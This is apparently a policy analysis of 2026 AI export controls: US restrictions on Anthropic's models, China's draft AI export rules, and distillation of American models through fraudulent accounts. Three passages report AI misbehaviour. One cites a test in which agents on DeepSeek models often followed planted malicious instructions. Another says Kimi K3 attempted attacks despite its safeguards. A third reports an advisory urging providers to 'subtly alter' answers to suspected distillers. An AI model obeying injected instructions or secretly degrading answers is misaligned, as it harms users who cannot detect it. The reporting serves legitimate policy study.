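The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a company at once and without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The new letter cited two legal grounds. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner in the world, including civilians in countries such as Canada.

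The harder legal question is what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company needed to repair the fault. The second is dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. The government would then have to show why it needed to ban all answers, including recipes and tax advice, to stop a few dangerous ones.

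The third possibility is that any use of the model counts as an export, and the letter seems to be based on this view. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as a service, which is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The deemed-export rule also applies only when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough.

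The department could answer that access to a model amounts to a release of its weights because access makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from one. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a release of its weights. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, but the existing rules make no distinction based on difficulty.

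Members of Congress seem to have doubted that the department had this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, describes the bill as clarifying the department's authority. But the guide also reports that the department has not treated cloud services as something it can control.

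Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm and customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the firm no longer urgently needed a ruling. In its November 2026 rule on rented computing, the department avoided the problem by licensing the chips in foreign data centres instead of their remote use.

### A partial exemption, then a reversal

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter, so Mythos 5, the more specialised model, returned first, to a short list of users, while the public version stayed unavailable.

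That same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Two White House offices had requested this. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release as "bad news". The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

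The Commerce Department removed all the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards. In return, Anthropic reportedly agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

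Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the policy "volatile" and said it undercut international work on AI safety. But in under three weeks, and without a new law, the government obtained promises of cooperation from one leading developer and a delayed launch from another.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and described it to a few companies at the White House on 4 August, but said they would not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the thresholds and the list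 of trusted partners are also secret. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that developers who were not invited may stay out because they do not know what they would be joining.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, as the 2025 rule did. Developers can therefore publish a model's weights without the review that closed models face, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the industry they were considering whether to include open models. Even if officials included them, the US would have little power over Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models.

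In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts about the framework that remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. This last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. In November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

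People who disagree about regulation have called this licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted this outcome when Trump signed the June order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. It also warns that a president could secretly favour one company or political party when deciding who gets early access. It acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and recommends that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

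No statute requires companies to submit their models, and a writer in Just Security, a law and policy journal, expects that courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorized. A developer could therefore refuse, but it would risk an "is informed" letter that cut off its newest product for weeks. A competitor might have a better model by the time the developer won in court, so most developers will probably comply.

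Anthropic and many of its critics agree on the remedy. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. CoCom's members at least had a list of controlled items and a deadline for answering requests, whereas AI developers do not know what threshold their models must stay under.

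### How allies and customers reacted

French President Emmanuel Macron warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A few days after the letter, he met Amodei at the G7 summit France was hosting in Evian. European customers had no remedy in their contracts, because Anthropic was obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski add that business continuity plans had not allowed for a supplier that is working normally but cannot restore the service. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the cutoff had hurt people who use such models to defend computer networks, the opposite of what officials intended.

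European officials already had a different worry about American suppliers. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, distinguishes two American powers that these officials tend to conflate. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off a service, as happened in June. The "long arm" is the power to compel an American company to hand over data stored abroad. A German customer of an American company is exposed to both even if the company's servers are in Frankfurt. Running an open-weight model on German-owned computers protects against both, though the chips still come from abroad.

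Competitors saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open weights so that they could control their own AI.

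Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three releases as responses to the letter. The advertising may have been a response, but the models must have been nearly ready already, because training one takes longer than a day. They also mention that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had built national models on Qwen. Both had done so in 2025, which suggests that governments were choosing Chinese weights for their price, quality and freedom to modify before the June cutoff gave them another reason.

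Graylin and Rosenwasser make a stronger argument about trust, but they overstate how many engineers a ban on foreign nationals affects. They write that it locks most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff were born abroad. Many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the letter did not affect.

### What a country without a leading developer can build

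Several governments were spending heavily on national AI before June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski compare their plans and find that all of them still depend on foreign suppliers.

| Country or group | Main plans | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | about $148 billion invested since early 2024, the Falcon open-weight models, a 5-gigawatt campus | American chips, on terms that limit cooperation with China |
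| Saudi Arabia | more than $100 billion planned, 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology, on American terms |
| European Union | a target of €200 billion, four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | AI chips |
| India | models for Indian languages, public digital services | chips and capital |
| Japan | selected models and computing power as a fallback | parts from global supply chains |

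Even a rich group of countries can be far behind the leaders. If all five European sites open, they will hold about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already in Colossus 2, a single American installation. Spending money does not remove the dependence on American companies either. In an index compiled by CNAS, about 70 per cent of national projects had foreign partners, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies may depend on an American chip maker instead, and chips are what Washington has the most practice in controlling.

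American officials can also attach conditions to access, as they did with the United Arab Emirates. An AI cutoff is easier to use than the aid cutoff threatened in the 1951 Battle Act, because officials can restore access within days and exempt any partner they choose.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise a country that starts with little to run existing models on its own computers for hospitals, ministries and power companies, and to secure legal authority over the data those models use. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs only a few million dollars. A team able to test and run such systems costs tens of millions a year, and without one a government cannot tell whether the model it has adopted is safe or works well.

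Whether this is enough depends on the task. Older or weaker models can sort security alerts, review code and decide which software to repair first, but open-weight models still trail closed ones on the hardest work. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, with closed American models. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 flaws. In a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

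The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary paying customers would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. A model like Kimi K3 would be a usable substitute in most offices in a country that had just lost its American service, but a weak one for its national cyber defence team. That team would also face attackers who can use the same open weights and sometimes gain access to closed models through false accounts.

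Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want allies to negotiate guarantees of access and also build a fallback. A guarantee would help only if Washington honoured it in a crisis, and they think such promises are never fully credible, which is partly why Europe built Galileo. As a fallback, they advise governments to keep their own copies of open weights and the computers to run them, rather than rely on downloading the next version. Most open weights now come from China, and Beijing could decide to keep future models within the country.

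## China's controls on AI exports, and each country's bans on the other's AI

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The draft leaves open most ways of supplying AI abroad, probably because Chinese companies have won so many foreign users by publishing their models' weights. Strict controls could have cut foreigners off from future Chinese models.

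### Why Chinese companies published their weights

American chip controls were part of the reason. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that chip restrictions and scarce funding led Chinese developers to focus on building efficient models and gaining users, and that many kept their models open to attract more users. The researcher Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups in particular had far less computing power and capital than their American competitors.

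Publishing weights eases the shortage of computing power, because customers run the model on their own chips. When DeepSeek had to restrict its API in early 2025, anyone with enough hardware could still download R1 and run it. Foreign companies that won't send data to servers in China can also run Chinese models on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave other reasons in 2024. He said secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, and that publishing helps attract talented staff.

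The drawback for the developer is that any cloud company can offer the same model, which keeps prices low. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai keep some of their models closed, perhaps for this reason.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring in more users. By March 2026, people had uploaded more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. No other model family had as many. But the count is a poor measure of use, since it includes hobby projects and copies that were only compressed to fit a smaller computer.

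OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. Chinese models' share of usage among the top models there rose from under 2 per cent to about 61 per cent within about two years.

That is weak evidence about the whole market. OpenRouter's figures miss most American sales, because most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini do so through an app, and large companies usually buy access from the developer or a big cloud provider. They also miss everyone who downloads Chinese weights and runs them privately. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily and have good reason to pick a cheap one. The figures also measure text processed, not money spent. If Chinese models cost a tenth as much as the others for the same text, a 61 per cent share of the text would be only about 14 per cent of the spending.

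*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to look in detail at how people use these models. Hugging Face's and OpenRouter's counts don't provide that detail, but they agree with each other. Low prices are also no longer the models' only attraction. *China* (2026), a note by the risk consultancy AKE, reports that in July independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

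### The talks of June and July 2026

The Chinese government stopped one company from taking its technology abroad before proposing any general rule. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong (2026) says in a Chinese magazine article, *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, that the case did much to bring about the new export rules.

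In June and early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, says the options covered both open and closed models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

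According to the same report, officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. That fear is a good reason to want a Chinese equivalent, as the founder of the security company 360 publicly demanded, but a less obvious reason to restrict exports, unless officials expected Chinese models to become equally dangerous in foreign hands. Chinese legal experts had discussed that possibility in May and proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to notify the government, more advanced technology should undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models should stay inside China.

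The talks continued for at least several weeks. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July Financial Times report that regulators were also consulting chip companies. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that China's wish to spread its models conflicts with its fear of what the more advanced ones could do.

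President Xi Jinping was still praising open source at Shanghai's World AI Conference that month, and Chinese laboratory leaders there said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Both accounts can be true, because officials can discuss limits on future models without asking laboratories to close existing ones. But Asia Society warned that the companies might be too confident that the policy would last.

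### What the draft would control

The commerce and science ministries' proposal, Announcement No. 48 (2026), would add 40 technologies (23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine) to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters (2026), 14 of these exports would be prohibited and the other 26 would be restricted, requiring a licence.

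The technical limits are in an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and Rong both describe. These are the main AI entries:

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | trained on "core data" and then offered as a service | trained on "important data", or above any one of three limits on computing, size and ranking |
| Agents | high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | agents that pass certain performance tests |
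| Hacking | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI-assisted search for software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | – | design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | – | technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data is the more sensitive category and includes data related to national security or the country's economic lifelines. The controls cover any model trained on either kind, regardless of its size.

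The draft restricts the core technology of any other model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The Biden administration chose the same limit on training operations in January 2025, but few Chinese models are likely to reach it before one of the other two. DeepSeek's V3 used about 5.5 per cent of its weights for each fragment of text. A model with 2 trillion weights that used the same proportion would use about 110 billion for each fragment. Training takes roughly six operations per weight used for each fragment, so this model would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 150 trillion fragments, ten times as many as V3.

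The ranking test has an advantage over the other two limits, which are fixed numbers that officials will have to raise as models improve. A model drops out of the top ten when competitors overtake it, so the ranking test loosens by itself. The ministry promises to remove outdated technologies promptly. American officials in the 1970s and 1980s had similar advice from the Bucy task force but mostly failed to follow it.

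Rong lists three Chinese models above 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ministries themselves have not named any model.

An agent would be restricted if, for example, it could reliably split a job into 20 or more steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools. Rong expects these tests to cover some office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A separate test, apparently meant for military uses, covers agents that make complex decisions within 200 milliseconds and beat 90 per cent of people at standard strategic games. That test could also cover the software behind some commercial video games, although companies could still export the games themselves.

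Some of these tests require success rates of 80 or 90 per cent, but an agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks used. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, so a company that wants to avoid a licence could choose harder tasks and report a lower score.

### What foreigners could still use

The commerce ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model running on its own servers does not transfer the model, so it would not need a licence.

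| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | outside the controls |
| lightweight version on the user's own device | outside the controls |
| weights that are already public | outside the controls |
| new release of open weights | automatic licence |
| deployment on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | licence needed, possibly automatic |
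| other local deployment abroad | licence needed |

The ministry's exclusion of online services covers only restricted models, not prohibited ones, so a model trained on core data could not be sold abroad through an API.

Chinese companies have reason to put models on foreign computers, because advanced chips are scarce in China and a server in Southeast Asia can answer customers there faster than one in Beijing. The automatic licence for a company's own cloud would help them do this while the government keeps a record of which models have left China. The draft offers the same treatment to Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad, have chips made in foreign factories or do joint research with foreign resources.

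Rong notes that companies could also still sell finished chips. But a company selling a complete data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips to a Middle Eastern customer would need a licence, because the sale would transfer the technology for linking the chips.

How the rules treat open weights matters most to foreign users. Anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so existing versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would stay available. A new release would need a licence, which the ministry says companies would get almost as soon as they applied. The exemption for public technology does not cover ERNIE 5.0, because it is closed.

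Even an automatic licence requires a developer to tell the government before it publishes, which would give officials a chance to object while they could still keep the weights in China. The United States has no such step, because its 2025 rule and its 2026 framework both left out open weights. If the draft becomes law, China, which supplies many of the best open weights, will also have a formal procedure for stopping their release.

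### The registration duty

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, whether by selling ownership to a foreigner, licensing the technology for use abroad, or coming under foreign control, as Manus nearly did. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. Companies must state the recipient, the destination, and the technology's use and expected price. The requirement also covers exports already under way.

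Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* that both had completed the procedure for open-source release and overseas licensing. The next day, MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to Token Runner. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

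*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) makes registration sound like approval, but registering is not the same as getting a licence. The two cases show that the government let leading companies go on publishing and licensing models in the rule's first week. They give little indication of how it would treat a more dangerous model, or how fast it would issue licences under the final rules.

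The public comment period closed on 15 November. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the registration duty remained in force and the prohibitions and licences were still proposals.

### How the Chinese draft differs from the American order

The commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and "not aimed at any particular country, region or entity". It wants to stop criminals and other hostile groups from using Chinese AI to attack critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), said the list would prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology while their governments restricted Chinese research. Rong also sees the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on governing AI.

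The timing offers little evidence that the draft was retaliation. China's mineral controls usually followed an American measure within days, while this draft came four months after the June order against Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian says officials began preparing it in the first half of the year and revised it after discussions with companies. The June order may have influenced the later versions, but the Manus sale had already given Beijing a reason to act.

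The June order cut off online use, while the Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using even the most advanced restricted models online. The draft is much more like the American rule of January 2025, which also did not restrict access through APIs.

Leaving online use unrestricted protects Chinese companies' sales and gives foreign customers less reason to fear a sudden cutoff. But it does little about the dangers the ministry says worry it most. A foreign criminal could use a restricted model through an API to look for vulnerabilities without having its weights. The developer would have to notice and block the account, as American developers try to do. Washington's order addressed this risk, but it also cut off a great many harmless users.

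Yuyuan Tantian says the United States sorts customers by country and political bloc, while China sets measurable limits that apply to everyone. China's draft does contain more published numbers than the American framework, which is secret. But the commerce ministry has promised easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body whose 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy. China's licences may therefore favour friendly countries too.

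Excluding online services is also only a policy choice. In July officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best models, and the draft would not prevent them from returning to the idea. Foreign customers who depend on a Chinese API are in much the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers were before June, except that many Chinese models also have published weights to fall back on.

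### American restrictions on Chinese AI

In October 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was stretching the concept of national security to suppress competitors, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also objected to new American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets, and asked the United States to use the AI dialogue the two governments had set up in September.

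American officials had worried about Chinese models since DeepSeek's R1 became popular in early 2025. The US Navy and several states soon barred DeepSeek from official devices, largely because its app sends users' data to servers in China. That September the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated the Chinese government's political claims more often than American models did.

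The worry about data applies to online services, not to copies of Qwen that an agency runs on its own computers. Political bias and weakness against malicious instructions, however, are in the weights and stay with every copy unless someone trains them out. A ban on Chinese services is therefore fairly easy to justify for sensitive government work, while the case for banning Chinese weights depends on how well an agency can test and correct a model. A ban on weights is also harder to enforce, since an American supplier may have built its product on Qwen.

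Some American politicians want to go further. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology in January 2025. AKE reports that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 reopened a debate in Washington about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips. Technology companies have published letters opposing restrictions on open weights.

Chips are a poor comparison for a US ban on Kimi K3, because copies of the model are already on American computers. A ban could still stop large companies from using it, since they have lawyers and auditors and would probably comply. Start-ups and university researchers would lose a cheap way to build and study AI, while foreign competitors would keep using the model. Criminals would keep their copies, as they could with encryption software in the 1990s.

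### Why American models are missing in China

China's restrictions on foreign AI are older and cover much more of the market. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. The rules require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens national security or social stability. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

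The rules have an effect similar to a ban on American models, although they do not name them. Regulators have accepted hundreds of Chinese services and, as far as is publicly known, none that runs on an American company's closed model. Apple therefore needed a local partner for the AI features on iPhones sold in China, and in 2025 Alibaba's chairman said Apple had chosen his company. The rules' stated purposes are security and control of content, but they also protect Chinese developers from their strongest competitors.

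These rules do not cover companies and laboratories that use a model internally without offering it to the public. Chinese programmers could therefore use foreign coding tools legally under them, if they could get access. Alibaba, however, has banned its own staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned companies, so engineers who still used the tool were probably breaking its terms. They may also have been sending Alibaba's source code to an American competitor.

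Because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve China, China's approval rules deprive Chinese users of less than they otherwise would. If only one side ended its restriction, little would change. Even if Washington and the American companies allowed sales to China, the public there would still have to wait for the internet regulator's approval. Something similar happened with the H200 chip, when Washington approved sales but Beijing told companies not to buy.

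## Distillation and theft as ways around the restrictions

The leading American AI companies do not serve China, but Chinese developers can still learn from American models through distillation, which means collecting the models' answers and training their own models on them. Distillation does not require smuggling chips or stealing model weights, and existing export controls do not cover it even when it is done on a large scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune.

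### Training on another model's answers

Suppose a small model often gets discount problems wrong. Given a shirt that costs $40 after a 20 per cent discount, it calculates the original price by adding 20 per cent to $40, which gives $48. A stronger model produces the correct working, in which $40 is 80 per cent of the original price, so the original price is $40 divided by 0.8, or $50. The developer saves the question with this worked answer, then trains the small model (the "student") to predict the answer from the stronger one (the "teacher"), one fragment of text at a time.

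If the student assigns a 10 per cent probability to the teacher's next fragment, "50", its error there is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Training changes the student's weights slightly to reduce the error. When the probability reaches 80 per cent, the error is about 0.2. After training on thousands of varied examples, which doesn't require the teacher's weights, the student usually divides by the right number in problems it has never seen.

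A teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude score answers, which would let DeepSeek's own model practise and learn from the scores. Other developers use a teacher model to write large numbers of practice tasks.

Distillation is legal and common, and most large developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese government encourages distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, but its documents don't tell companies to distill American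 models.

### What the student still needs

Distillation transfers skills well when a computer can check the answers. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, solved 73 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest. A second model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error without R1's solutions, solved 47 per cent. The result also depends on the ability of the model being trained. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the same 800,000 examples, solved only 29 per cent.

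Distillation transfers broad knowledge less well. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but barely improved on tasks that the examples did not cover. Sunny Cheung, who analysed more than 60 Chinese military papers on distillation, told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is "much harder" than getting it to produce the right output, according to TechRadar. The R1 experiment suggests that distillation can transfer reasoning if the training examples include it. R1 showed its reasoning in full, whereas American developers often hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary.

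A distilled model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals. Anthropic therefore warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted attacks when British and American government testers asked it to, despite its safeguards. This may be because Moonshot chose weak safeguards, rather than because of distillation.

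Distillation avoids the need for the chips Washington restricts only in the last step of training. TechRadar argues more broadly that it does not need them, because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. In a project described by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 3,000 tokens (fragments of text), one pass through them would take the equivalent of about ten hours on a single Nvidia H100. Alibaba had originally trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the same speed, training the 72B model on that many would take more than five million hours.

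A university with a few chips can distil a useful skill into an existing model, but a company that wants to compete with the leaders first needs a base model nearly as good as theirs, and it also needs chips to serve its customers. Anthropic, which has long supported chip controls, argues that the controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training, and this is probably right for the largest models.

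### The accusations

Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from. The committee also quotes OpenAI as saying that R1 had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of OpenAI's models. This similarity is weaker evidence, because by then the internet was full of text written by ChatGPT, and any developer that trained on web pages would have picked some up.

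Later that month, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, mainly on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In June, it told two senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had run a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

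| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, made less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February. These figures cover only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected. If each answer had 2,000 fragments of text, all four campaigns together would have produced about 90 billion fragments, well under 1 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of text can make a large difference at the end of training, as the R1 experiment showed.

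Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records.

A single request for distillation usually looks like any other customer's, so developers search for large numbers of similar requests from accounts that seem connected. Resellers make this harder by mixing such requests with ordinary traffic, and new accounts replace the ones that developers ban. OpenAI's memo, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026), suggests that the company's blocking had not ended the problem. The problem extends beyond China. Google reported a rise in distillation of its Gemini models, with requests coming from several countries and one campaign using more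 than 100,000 prompts.

On 8 September three US security agencies accused StepFun, Z.ai and the four companies in the table of industrial-scale distillation. Their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

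Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them. Those models were released in August and September 2025, long after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, or got the dates wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models they say Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published its weights under a permissive licence. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the details with caution.

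The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. According to Gus Weiss, the CIA did something similar in the 1980s when it let Soviet buyers obtain faulty chips. But the CIA knew from the Farewell papers what Moscow had ordered, while an AI company may only suspect that a customer is distilling its model. The Next Web notes that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

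### Beijing's reply and Washington's hesitation

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li also complain that the advisory provided no evidence.

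The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) does describe prominent American developers building products on Chinese open weights. But this is a poor parallel to what Anthropic alleges, since the Chinese developers published those weights for others to use, while Anthropic says the Chinese companies got Claude's answers through false accounts. The ministry's claim that distillation itself is normal is stronger. The dispute is about deception and broken contracts, which governments do not usually treat as threats to national security.

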